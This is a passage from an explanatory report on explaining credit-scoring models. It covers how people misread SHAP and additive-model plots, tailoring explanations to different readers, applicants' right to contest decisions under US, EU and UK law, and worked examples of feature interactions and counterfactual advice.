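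Surfaces, which show the joint effect of two features, are harder to read than curves. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) reports the standard defence of these pairwise terms, made by the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and colleagues, which is that they stay intelligible because analysts can draw them as heatmaps. The CALM paper tested this with 25 people and a model of bicycle hire. The 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning answered 31% of the questions correctly using an ordinary curve and a heatmap, and 65% using CALM's separate curves. The order of the two tasks was not balanced, so practice may explain some of the difference, but 31% is a poor score for specialists using a standard plot. In the user study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool for showing interactions, participants with long experience of machine learning also found the interaction plot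 the hardest part. Lay readers have trouble with two-feature plots as well.

Schwartz and colleagues may have run into this difficulty. They plot the interaction between loan amount and income and conclude that high earners with small loans default more than low earners with large ones, which they call contrary to basic financial reasoning. But an interaction plot normally shows only the adjustment left after the separate effects of the two variables, so it can look reversed even when the total effect is sensible.

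### What data scientists do with the plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted six kinds of problem in census data about who earned more than $50,000. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which put a sharp spike in the model's predictions at that age. They watched 11 data scientists examine a model, six with InterpretML's additive-model plots and five with SHAP. The participants noticed 2.5 of the problems on average, and only four questioned the spike. One participant using the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

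In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, no more than 6% could accurately say what the score axis on any of the plots measured, yet most still leaned towards deploying the model. People read the additive-model plots more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP plots. When Kaur and colleagues scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, additive-model users lost more confidence in the model than SHAP users did. Some of the researchers had helped create InterpretML, though they registered their comparisons in advance.

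Later work suggests that lead is fragile. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners five questions about similar census data. Those with additive-model plots got 44% right and those with SHAP plots got 42%. A group with no ready-made plots got 59% right, but took about 20 minutes, compared with about four for the others. This suggests that a finished plot encourages people to stop at the first plausible answer, whichever kind of model is behind it. It doesn't show that people do better without explanations, because the group without ready-made plots could call up hints and write code to make its own.

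Experience may not help people much in reading SHAP plots. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 23 data scientists use SHAP on records of *Titanic* passengers. The novices answered 81% of the questions correctly and the experts 74%, partly because the experts skimmed the plots. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, and nobody in the study used a readable model.

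Defenders of readable models can reply that somebody who does look closely will find the error in the model itself and can fix it there. SHAP's plots also showed the spike at age 38, but removing it from boosted trees means correcting the data and retraining. In an additive model, an analyst can flatten that part of the curve and know exactly which predictions will change. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) goes further, with a method for finding many additive models of nearly equal accuracy, so that an expert who distrusts a curve in one model can switch to another with a more sensible curve.

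If the lender publishes the model, outsiders can look for errors too. The person who complained to vzbv about SCHUFA's credit card criterion could point to a particular rule because SCHUFA had published it, although they misread it.

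## The case for fitting explanations to each reader

Some researchers and practitioners think explanations commonly fail because the bank gives everybody the same one. They think the debate between defenders of post-hoc explanation and of readable models misses this problem. The two sides disagree about which model a bank should use, but both mostly judge an explanation by how well it matches the model. A SHAP chart can be faithful to the model, and a table of points can be the model itself, without telling a particular reader what she wanted to know.

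### One refusal, several questions

On this view, an explanation is an answer to a particular reader's question. When Dana's bank refuses her a loan, the model validator may ask whether the model treats card use sensibly across thousands of applicants. Ben, the loan officer, wants to know if the model has missed anything about Dana. If she tells him she paid off a card last week, he needs to know how old the model's card data is, which no attribution shows. Dana wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what would get her the loan. "Card use adds 4 percentage points" doesn't directly answer any of these questions.

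This may also explain some misreadings of explanations. The people Xuan and colleagues interviewed made mistakes mainly when they guessed at something an explanation left out. If that is typical, a bank could prevent many inferences that go beyond the explanation by answering the reader's question, without teaching anyone to read an ICE curve.

Fitting an explanation to a reader can mean changing the calculation as well as the wording. People often ask for an explanation because a decision surprised them. The CFA Institute report gives the example of a customer who asks why a lender refused him when he had received similar loans before. Suppose Dana got such a loan two years ago, when the same model put her risk at 8%, and it now puts her risk at 14%. She wants to know what has changed, so a comparison with the average applicant is not much use to her. If the bank uses her old application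 as the reference, SHAP divides the 6-point rise among the features and gives zero to any feature that has stayed the same.

### Twenty people who work with financial AI

Evite and colleagues asked twenty people in finance what matters most when a firm deploys AI. The interviews took place between April and November 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Ten participants worked at banks, five at companies that sell AI, two at development banks, two at consultancies and one at an electronic money issuer. The paper labels two of them regulators, but they had oversight roles inside firms. No outside supervisors or loan applicants took part. Most of the institutions were in Europe, where the rules are comparatively strict.

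Each participant ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and then explained the ranking. Accuracy mattered because a wrong answer makes the other qualities worthless. One bank strategist said a client who got an inaccurate answer would never use the tool again. Compliance mattered because a firm cannot deploy a system without it. A manager who certifies AI systems said a system with no explainability would not get approval. Two project managers at the same bank said the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making, though this is the managers' account of the rules and not a statement from the authorities.

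Evite and colleagues call accuracy and compliance non-negotiable based on their reading of the reasons participants gave, not a tally of the rankings. They were sensible not to run statistics on the rankings, since a low rank could mean opposite things. Some participants ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. One treated accuracy as secondary because he considered it a "solved problem" for the stable models his bank is allowed to use. Others would accept some loss of accuracy to get a model that people could understand, which fits badly with calling accuracy non-negotiable.

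Participants discussed ease of understanding mainly as what decides whether anybody uses a system. The clearest example comes from a developer whose team, on a project in Asia, built a credit model from data such as app logins and cash machine use. He showed SHAP plots to the business team, who could not follow them because they were "so used to the regression coefficients". So he translated the plots by hand, sorting the features into those with a linear effect, an inverse effect and a complex one. The bank then used the model and, by his account, enlarged its credit card base by 40%. Others have a language model do the translation, and one participant insisted that somebody must keep checking the results by hand.

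Readers also differ in how much time they have. A project manager was happy to start a job in the evening and read the output the next morning, but financial crime investigators have to clear their cases in one to three days. The manager who certifies AI systems described explanations that get less technical at each step, because the earlier ones are for developers and auditors and the last is for the customer, who hears something like "no, because your balance is too low".

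These interviews are good evidence that staff find SHAP plots hard to use and that somebody has to translate them. They are weaker evidence that the translation worked, because nobody checked what the business team believed about the model after the developer sorted its features and the team adopted it.

### Letting different readers compare the same designs

Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, showed the same set of designs to several kinds of reader. They first had seven academics and industry professionals rate what an explanation should do, from zero to two stars. Helping people understand how to change a decision scored highest, at 1.8, while being compact scored 1.3. The team then created up to five designs for each of four types of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals, decision rules, and a handful of similar past cases,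 some with the same outcome and some with the opposite one.

In the first phase, six end users judged the designs. Three were underwriters at a business lender, and three were consultants at a car insurer who assessed designs for explaining suspected fraud. All six compared every pair of designs within each type, then rated each design on eleven criteria such as ease of use. The second phase was a workshop with a compliance officer, a developer and two consultants who build explainable AI. Each divided 100 imaginary dollars among the designs of each type.

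Maathuis and colleagues conclude that end users prefer concise, visual explanations, such as a few rules or a plot of the applicant's risk beside similar cases. They say the other stakeholders often want more complete explanations, such as a full decision tree. The table shows each group's favourites. The letters label the designs within each type, so design A for rules is unrelated to design A for counterfactuals.

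| Type of explanation | Underwriters | Insurance consultants | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | D | A, with D one point behind | D |
| Counterfactual | A and D | D | C and D |
| Decision rules | B and E | B | C, with B close behind |
| Similar cases | C | E | A |

The groups agreed more than the conclusion suggests. One attribution design and one counterfactual design ranked first, or very nearly first, with every group. For rules, the workshop's favourite was the design that end users rated least concise, which fits the claimed split, but it beat the end users' favourite only narrowly, $32.50 to $31.25.

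The groups clearly differed only on similar cases, where the workshop members gave almost half their money to a design that both groups of end users had ranked last. The workshop members wanted concise tables and the end users liked risk plots, so the split was not between short and complete explanations. By mistake, the underwriters never saw the insurance consultants' favourite design. Only ten people took part, so any of these differences could be due to chance, and Maathuis and colleagues call the work exploratory.

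This gives a bank a reason to ask its own staff before choosing a design, but it doesn't show that every group needs a different one.

### Sorting readers by job

The CFA Institute offers a ready-made list of readers in six groups.

- Regulators and compliance officers
- Internal auditors
- Risk managers
- Data scientists and developers
- Traders and portfolio managers
- Consumers and investors

The last group combines loan applicants and investors, which the full report lists separately. Their questions have little in common, since applicants want to know why the lender rejected them and investors want to know whether a fund suits them.

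The list leaves out the loan officer. The closest entry is the risk team, whose needs include stress tests that would not help Ben with a single application. The list also groups compliance officers, who have to defend the bank's model, with the regulators who inspect it. This pairing is doubtful because Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that regulators, firms and vendors have distinctly different views of the key risks.

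The entry for loan applicants has a bigger problem. It says they need confidence that AI systems do not discriminate. Dana needs a way to find out whether the bank's model discriminates, because a well-written letter from the bank could give her that confidence even if it does.

A person's role is only a rough guide to what they will ask, because their questions change over time. Before she applies, Dana might want to know how the model generally treats new accounts, and after a refusal she wants to know how it treated hers. Ben needs one kind of explanation to decide a case and another when an auditor asks him about it a year later.

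### Somebody has to know the model

Whoever at the bank chooses what each reader sees must first understand the model. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 34% of firms reported a complete understanding of their AI and 46% reported only a partial one, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The firms rated their own understanding, and the figures are two years old.

Firms still depend on the third-party models that the Bank linked to these figures. The Bank of England and the FCA repeated the survey in 2026, and Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports the result for the systems that matter most to the firms. Even if a lender can run SHAP on a supplier's model, it may not know how the supplier defined a feature or why the model includes it, both of which a validator would ask.

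### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Maathuis and colleagues asked people which designs they liked and how well they felt they understood them, but did not test whether anyone drew correct conclusions. Feeling that they understood a design was only weakly correlated with choosing it as their favourite (0.24 for the underwriters and 0.21 for the insurance consultants, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Ease of use was more strongly correlated, at 0.50 and 0.51. In 10 of 24 cases, a person's favourite was not the design they had rated highest overall.

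An explanation design can be popular and still confuse people. The insurance consultants' favourite design for similar cases showed the boundary between outcomes as a wave. Maathuis and colleagues report that this confused people, because the wave suggested a soft, uncertain boundary while the model sorted cases into fixed categories. The consultants had rated the design 4.7 out of 5 both for being easy to understand and for seeming correct.

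The designs also did poorly on what the seven professionals had wanted most, which was to help people change a decision and, second, to encourage them to take action. When the end users rated the designs, actionability got the lowest average score from the insurance consultants and the joint lowest from the underwriters. The professionals also wanted explanations to reduce over-reliance on AI and reveal bias, but neither phase measured those goals.

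Supporters of tailoring can fairly answer that these are faults in the testing, and that a bank should test its explanations on the questions its readers really ask. But the case for tailoring still depends on tests that Maathuis and colleagues did not run. Ratings are a poor substitute for those tests, because explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their judgement, according to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) reviewed earlier research in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* and found no straightforward answer even to whether explanations are generally better than none.

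### What a short version leaves out

"No, because your balance is too low" is a good answer for a customer in a hurry. But if the model counts a low balance heavily only for people who have recently opened an account, this answer is true but leaves out the fact that she could also have got a different decision by waiting a few months. The business team in Asia faced a similar problem. A label such as "complex" covers every feature whose effect rises and then falls or depends on another feature, so it gives no detail about the features that people most need explained.

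Omissions can affect staff too. Workshop members noticed that the attribution designs showed only factors that raised the risk, and worried that staff would accept a negative result without questioning it. The CFA Institute report also warns that an explanation can be so simple that it misleads, but it still recommends tailoring explanations to the reader.

The usual answer is to layer explanations, with a short one first and more detail for anyone who asks. Maathuis and colleagues suggest layered or customisable explanations, and the manager who certifies AI systems already works in much this way. Layers suit an auditor, who knows there is more to find and has the authority to demand it. They help Dana less, because the bank decides what her letter says, and if it gives her one sentence, she may not realise that an interaction lies behind it.

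### Several accounts of one decision

A bank that writes separate explanations for separate readers may contradict itself when two of them ask the same question. The validator's averages, Ben's attribution and Dana's counterfactual don't conflict, because they answer different questions. But if Ben and Dana both ask for the main reason, Ben's screen might compare her with approved applicants who resemble her and give her missed payment. Her letter, from a different system, might compare her with approved applicants in general and give card use. Sudjianto and Burakov found that changing the comparison group in this way can change the main reason. Both answers could be correct, but if Dana phones Ben, she will reasonably suspect that one of them is false.

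Supporters reply that a bank should write several versions of an explanation from one record. For each decision, it would store the model version, the reference and the attributions, and check every letter and screen against them. Evite and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask each firm to document the trade-offs it makes for each audience and give its reasons in advance. They also propose standard templates for high-risk models, and involving compliance officers and business users early, not just when the bank validates the model.

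This deals with most accidental contradictions, since a program can check whether the main reason in a letter matches the one on file. But it limits how far a bank can tailor the calculation. If Dana's explanation compares her with her own application of two years ago, its main reason may legitimately differ from Ben's. The letter then has to state the comparison, which makes it longer and gives her one more thing to understand. These two studies don't show whether applicants would notice or follow such a statement, because all their participants worked in or for the industry.

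## The case for putting the right to challenge first

A refused applicant wants the loan, or at least a way to get a wrong decision corrected, and may have no interest in how the credit model works. Some lawyers and philosophers therefore judge an explanation by what it lets her do, and they call the goal contestability. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, uses the term for the ways people can challenge an algorithmic decision, such as controlling the input data, asking for a revision or auditing the system.

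### Correcting, contesting and changing

Suppose the missed payment on Dana's record belongs to another customer with a similar name. SHAP would correctly show that it adds 3 percentage points to her risk, and a scorecard would deduct the right number of points for it. Both explanations could be accurate and easy to follow, but the bank would still be refusing Dana partly because of someone else's missed payment. She is the person most likely to notice the error. To do that, she needs to see the data the bank used, but she doesn't need to know how boosted trees work.

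Dana may have grounds to challenge the refusal even when the data is right. Perhaps she missed the payment because the bank's own website was down that day, or the model penalises something the law protects. She then needs a reason specific enough to dispute and a person with the authority to overrule the model. If she accepts the refusal and wants to qualify next time, she needs to know what target to meet.

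According to this argument, an explanation has failed if it gives her no grounds to do any of this, however faithful or clear it is. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites legal scholars who derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who bases the right to an explanation on people's need to speak up for themselves in an informed way.

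*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that, for legal purposes, AI should be justifiable rather than explainable. If an applicant is refused credit because a model marks people down for driving an old car, "age of automobile" explains the refusal. A justification would also have to show why an old car is a fair reason to refuse credit.

### What US lenders have to tell people

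The car example comes from official guidance on the US rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives for a refusal must be specific and must be the principal ones. *Comment for 1002.9*, a commentary on these duties from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even when applicants may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as with "age of automobile".

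But a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. The notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A bank could write "length of credit history" to the applicant with 24 years of credit and leave her to guess which way it counted. The commentary also lets lenders choose the reasons by comparing her either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and it does not tell them to say in the notice which comparison they used. Sudjianto and Burakov's results suggest that a choice like this can change the main reason.

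In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular (CFPB, 2024), it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule. The same circular described refusal notices as a way to expose discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct lenders' mistakes, which is close to the argument for contestability.

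The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), removing its plain public warning that complexity does not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. The Act and the regulation still require those reasons, because the circulars only stated the bureau's policy and created no legal requirements of their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets the legal position the same way.

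On the same day, the CFPB withdrew guidance on investigating credit report disputes, a change that may matter more to someone in Dana's position. The Fair Credit Reporting Act still requires those investigations. From 1 January 2027, Colorado law will also require explanations of consequential decisions.

Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B requires anyone to test whether applicants understand adverse action notices. A lender complies if the reasons it gives are accurate and specific.

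### Overlapping rights in the EU

An applicant in the EU may have rights under three laws, each with a different scope.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the applicant can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, human intervention, a chance to contest | 2018 |
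| Consumer Credit Directive | Any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, a chance to give her view, a review of the assessment and the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes credit scoring | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

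Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have widened the GDPR right. In December 2023, the Court held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that a credit bureau's score is an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A bureau can no longer avoid the rules by arguing that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

The other case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of a poor score from the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). She later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but could not find out how the bureau had produced the first one.

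In February 2025 the Court ruled (C-203/22) that the bureau had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand and use to challenge the result. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which Bauer and colleagues interpret as a counterfactual explanation.

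A company that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant sees. This process works unevenly. Bauer and colleagues explain that in Germany only the civil courts enforce the right, and those courts cannot examine the secret without letting the other side see it. They say SCHUFA has responded by using only logistic regression and boosted trees, showing consumers simplified explanations, and disclosing full details only to data protection authorities.

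In 2025, a regional court in Bayreuth made a more exact demand, ordering a credit bureau to disclose what the score would have been without each piece of data. The bureau can calculate this once it has decided what replaces the missing value, but when features interact, their separate effects do not sum to the total difference in risk. In the earlier two-feature example, the refused applicant's risk was 14% and the reference applicant's was 5%, a gap of 9 percentage points. Replacing only her card use would lower her risk by 7 points and replacing only her missed payments would lower it by 6, for a total of 13.

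The Consumer Credit Directive closes a loophole in the GDPR. If Ben makes the final decision himself after looking at Dana's score, her bank might argue that the decision was not solely automated and the GDPR right does not apply. The directive's right requires only that the assessment involve automated processing. Its rules are only two weeks old, though, and depend on national laws. Austria's took effect on 20 November, according to APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Spain was late, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported in early October that Brussels had given the country two months to adapt its rules.

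The AI Act's timetable is less clear. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for credit scoring and similar high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The final text from the Council of the EU does not list Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, among the postponed provisions. That right may therefore already apply, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply yet. Even after December 2027, the Act will apply to a private lender's existing model only if the model's design changes significantly.

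All three laws call for explanations that are clear, meaningful or intelligible. None of these provisions requires a lender to test an explanation on applicants first, so whether people can understand it may come up only after someone complains.

### The UK's partial duty to test

UK lenders come closest to being required to test their communications with customers. The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that took effect in 2023, requires firms to communicate in ways their customers are likely to understand, so that customers can make informed decisions. Firms must test communications before sending them where appropriate, and must monitor their effects afterwards. However, the firm initially decides whether a refusal letter needs testing, and the Duty has no equivalent of the US list of principal reasons. The FCA has also run its own experiment on explaining credit decisions.

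Parliament rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. The old law banned significant decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions such as consent, but the new one generally allows them, with tighter limits where a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. In return, Dana could get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Act does not require the lender to check that she understands the information.

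### The smallest change that would have meant approval

The counterfactual that the Court of Justice hinted at would give Dana a target. A program finds one by looking for the smallest feasible change that brings her predicted risk below the cut-off:

$$\min_{x'\in A(x)}\ \sum_j \frac{|x'_j-x_j|}{s_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<c$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record and $x'$ is the altered one. $A(x)$ is the set of altered records that the designers regard as feasible, $f$ is the model's predicted risk and $c$ is the cut-off. The sum measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The program divides each change by a scale $s_j$ before adding it to the sum, because card use is measured in percentage points and account age in months. Like SHAP, the program only needs to be able to run the model.

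In this example, again with invented figures, Dana's risk is 14% and the cut-off is 10%. The bank counts a change of 30 points in card use, ten months in account age or two missed payments as one unit of distance. Three altered versions of Dana's record would pass.

| Altered record | Distance | Risk | Can Dana do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, newest account nine months old | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 9.7% | No, the payment was late |
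| Card use 49% | 1.1 | 9.9% | Yes, if she has the money |
| Card use 58%, newest account eight months old | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 9.8% | Yes, in four months |

The first record is the closest, but the program rejects it because Dana cannot undo a late payment, and reports 49% card use instead. Which record is closest depends on the scale as well as on Dana's finances. If the bank had counted 20 points of card use as one unit, the second distance would be 1.65 and the third 1.6, and Dana would have received different advice from the same model.

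A lender can soften this by offering applicants a choice of counterfactuals. DiCE, a widely used program, searches for several at once, favouring those that are close to the applicant's record and different from each other.

### When the advice fails

Even an applicant who reads a counterfactual correctly may be unable to use it. In one of the options that Bauer and colleagues give for Bob, his income rises from 40,000 to 60,000. A designer might reasonably mark income as changeable, since many people get raises, but Bob may be living on a fixed pension. A designer can also mark something as fixed when it can change. Dana's model counts missed payments over the past year, so hers will drop out of the count if she waits, but a program that treats the past as fixed would never list waiting as an option.

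Counterfactuals also describe changes to a record that people may not be able to make in isolation. The 49% figure assumes that nothing else about Dana changes. If she pays off part of her card debt with a new loan, she will have another new account, and the model may score her no better than before. A lower prediction also doesn't necessarily make her a safer borrower, because the model has learned only that people with low card use tend to repay. Bauer and colleagues warn that financially literate borrowers could adjust the visible features without changing their underlying risk.

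If enough people did so, low card use would stop being a sign of a careful borrower, and the bank would retrain its model, which could make its earlier advice useless. Suppose Dana spends six months getting her card use down to 49%, but by then a new version of the model puts the same record at 10.4%. The bank refuses her again, even though she has done everything the letter described. Lowering the cut-off to 9% could have the same result.

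The letter was accurate for the old model, and none of the explanation rules above makes its advice binding on the bank. A careful bank could state how long its advice will hold, or search for a record with a risk of 8% so that small changes to the model would not alter the decision. On Dana's ICE curve, that would mean getting card use below 40%, which would be harder for her.

### Good advice can hide a mistake

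The researchers who popularised counterfactuals in 2017 also suggested that they could help people contest decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that both counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for this. Dana's case shows one reason. If the missed payment is not hers, the first altered record in the table could have alerted her to the mistake, because one of its two changes removes that payment. But the program discarded that record because nobody can change a past payment. She instead gets a letter about card use and pays off more debt than she would have needed to with correct data.

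Limiting counterfactuals to feasible changes makes them more useful as advice but less useful as evidence for a challenge. A bank that wants to support both uses should send the data it relied on along with the target. Even then, a counterfactual takes the model's rule as given, so Dana can learn from it how to meet the rule but not whether the rule is justified.

### Can people contest what they do not understand?

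Critics of this approach say understanding should come first, because people need to understand a decision before they can see that it is wrong. The Court of Justice has said that an explanation must let people both understand and challenge a decision. If Dana's card use counts heavily only because of the missed payment, but her letter mentions only card use, she may waste her appeal disputing a figure that is correct.

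Supporters reply that correction and review can work without that kind of understanding. Dana doesn't need to know how the model works to compare a list of late payments with her bank statements. The Consumer Credit Directive lets her ask for a review without first identifying a fault in the model. She can bring a payslip or explain the website failure, and it is then the job of someone at the bank, rather than Dana, to work out what difference that makes.

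I think the reply succeeds for errors in the data.

The case is less convincing for errors in the model. If Ben runs the same record through the same model, he will get 14% again, so a useful review needs either new information or a reviewer who is willing to doubt the score. Ben can rarely tell from a single file that the model is at fault.

Bauer and colleagues propose giving this work to a neutral body that would keep lenders' models and training data confidential. It would send applicants a plain report on their own case and give regulators a description of the whole model, so that experts could look for faults no applicant could see. They suggest judging a pilot partly by how often it resolves contested decisions, which is a better test than asking whether people liked the report. But the applicant would still have to understand the report, including how likely a change in her behaviour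 is to change her score.

Review on request also helps only the people who ask for it. If Dana's letter says "payment history" and she remembers paying a bill late some years ago, she may assume the bank means that payment and never find out about the other customer.

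## How people misread feature interactions

When two features interact, SHAP splits their joint effect between them, but its chart doesn't show the split. A reader who takes each number as the feature's own effect can be badly wrong, sometimes even about whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

### Two warning signs that cancel out

Suppose a lender's model considers whether an applicant has recently changed jobs and whether she has recently moved house. Ruth has done both. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 12% or more. The figures are invented.

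| Recent job change | Recent move | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 12% |

The reference applicant, who has neither changed jobs nor moved, has a 10% risk. Either event alone doubles the risk to 20%, but both together raise it only to 12%, perhaps because people who do both have often moved for a better job. In the Shapley calculation, the job change raises the risk by 10 percentage points if it is added first and lowers it by 8 if it is added after the move, for an average of +1. The move also gets +1, so Ruth's chart starts at 10%, adds 1 point for each event and ends at 12%.

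Ruth would probably conclude that with only one of these events on her record, her risk would be 11% and she would get the loan. So she waits until the move no longer counts as recent and applies again, but the model puts her risk at 20%. She needed to wait until both events were off her record, which would have lowered her risk to 10%.

The chart contained no error. A different model could give 11% for the job change alone, 11% for the move alone and 12% for both. That model has no interaction, and its SHAP chart for Ruth would be identical, but her plan would have worked under it. Even an expert could not tell from the chart which of the two models the lender uses, or whether Ruth's plan would work.

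### Two warning signs that reinforce each other

Omar has a large existing debt and an irregular income. For someone with neither, the model predicts a risk of 5%. The debt alone raises the risk to 7%, the irregular income alone raises it to 9%, and both together raise it to 25%. The debt adds 2 percentage points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, an average of 9. The irregular income adds 4 or 18, an average of 11.

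From the chart, Omar would expect paying off the debt to bring him down to 16%, which still means a refusal if his lender also has a 12% cut-off. The model would actually give him 9%, so the chart discourages him from doing something that would work, whereas Ruth's encouraged her to try something that failed.

An interaction value measures how far the joint effect of two features departs from the sum of their separate effects:

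$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{first only})-v(\text{second only})+v(\text{neither})$$

Here $v$ is the predicted risk. For Omar, $I$ is 25 − 7 − 9 + 5 = 14. For Ruth, it is 12 − 20 − 20 + 10 = −18. SHAP gives each feature its separate effect plus half the interaction, so Omar's debt gets 2 + 7 = 9 and Ruth's job change gets 10 − 9 = 1. In a two-feature model, anyone who subtracts a feature's attribution to predict the risk without that feature will be wrong by half the interaction, which is 7 points for Omar and 9 for Ruth.

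People seem to find this division natural. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a small test in which 34 online workers divided the credit for a predicted disease risk between a fever and a cough. The most common answer was an equal split. But people can agree that a split is fair without knowing how the predicted risk would change if the cough went away.

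### The mistakes that follow

Ruth's mistake was to read a contribution as the effect of a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this reading can be wrong for any method whose attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference, and which handles each feature separately when the model is a plain sum. SHAP meets both conditions. If the type of model is flexible enough, then for any attribution and any way the prediction might respond to small changes in the feature, some model of that type has both. A positive SHAP value is therefore compatible with a prediction that rises, falls or stays the same as the feature increases. Without further assumptions, nobody can be sure that using the attribution to predict the effect of a change will work better than guessing.

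The theorem applies even to models with one feature, where there are no interactions, because SHAP compares the applicant with a reference that may be far from her current values, while she is asking about a small change to them. Interactions are another source of error. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of several datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, methods that look only at small changes, including LIME, could do better.

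Lenders can supply some of the missing assumptions. If a bank builds its model so that predicted risk never falls as late payments rise, as Nair and colleagues recommend, the reader knows the direction of that effect without consulting SHAP, but not its size. No such rule would suit job changes in the model Ruth's lender uses, because a job change raises predicted risk for some people and lowers it for others.

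An ICE curve would have prevented Ruth's mistake, because it shows how the prediction changes when one feature changes and the rest stay the same. But people can also make mistakes by adding up the changes from separate curves. Each of Ruth's curves shows a rise of 8 points if that event is removed, so she might expect 28% with both removed. Omar's curves show falls of 16 and 18 points, which add up to 34 points, more than his entire predicted risk.

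| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 12% | 25% |
| Without the move (Ruth) or the debt (Omar), as guessed from SHAP | 11% | 16% |
| The same change, run through the model | 20% | 9% |
| Without either feature, as guessed by adding ICE effects | 28% | −9% |
| The same change, run through the model | 10% | 5% |

SHAP is right about the combined effect of returning both features to their reference values, because its contributions add up to the resulting change in the model's output. A counterfactual that lists both changes is also right if Ruth makes both, but making only one would leave her worse off than making neither.

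People also mistakenly apply one applicant's pattern to another. Suppose Omar's sister has an equally large debt and a steady salary. If she looks at his chart, she will think she loses 9 points for the debt, when she loses only 2. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied how people build a picture of a whole model from explanations of single cases. They watched 40 people without technical training use a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values, and ran an unsupervised version with 107 crowd workers. Participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

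People also mistake correlation for causation. Suppose Ruth's brother has changed jobs but not moved, and the model predicts a 20% chance that he will default. If he rented a flat across the street, the prediction would fall to 12%. But if the pattern comes from people who relocate for better jobs, his move wouldn't help him repay.

For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople about house prices, diabetes risk, self-driving cars and bird recognition. Some participants assumed that attributions were causal or that features acted independently, usually when they were looking for a way to improve an outcome. One saw that body weight had a larger attribution than exercise and said, "I think I will focus on changing what I ate." Another planned to focus on blood sugar and ignore calorie intake because its attribution was lower, as if the two were unrelated.

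### Nine people and a credit card limit

The interviews by Xuan and colleagues are the closest evidence from a credit task. The nine participants had all applied for a credit card at some point, and none had formal training in machine learning. They looked at the case of Alex, who had asked for a higher credit card limit and received a score of 31 from a neural network that used six features. For each of three explanations, they had two minutes to study it and then answered four questions using that explanation alone:

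- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a given feature help or hurt?
- If that feature increased and the others stayed the same, would the score go up or down?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

No single explanation can answer all four questions. The table shows how many participants drew a conclusion that the explanation did not support. "Supported" means that Xuan and colleagues judged the explanation able to answer the question.

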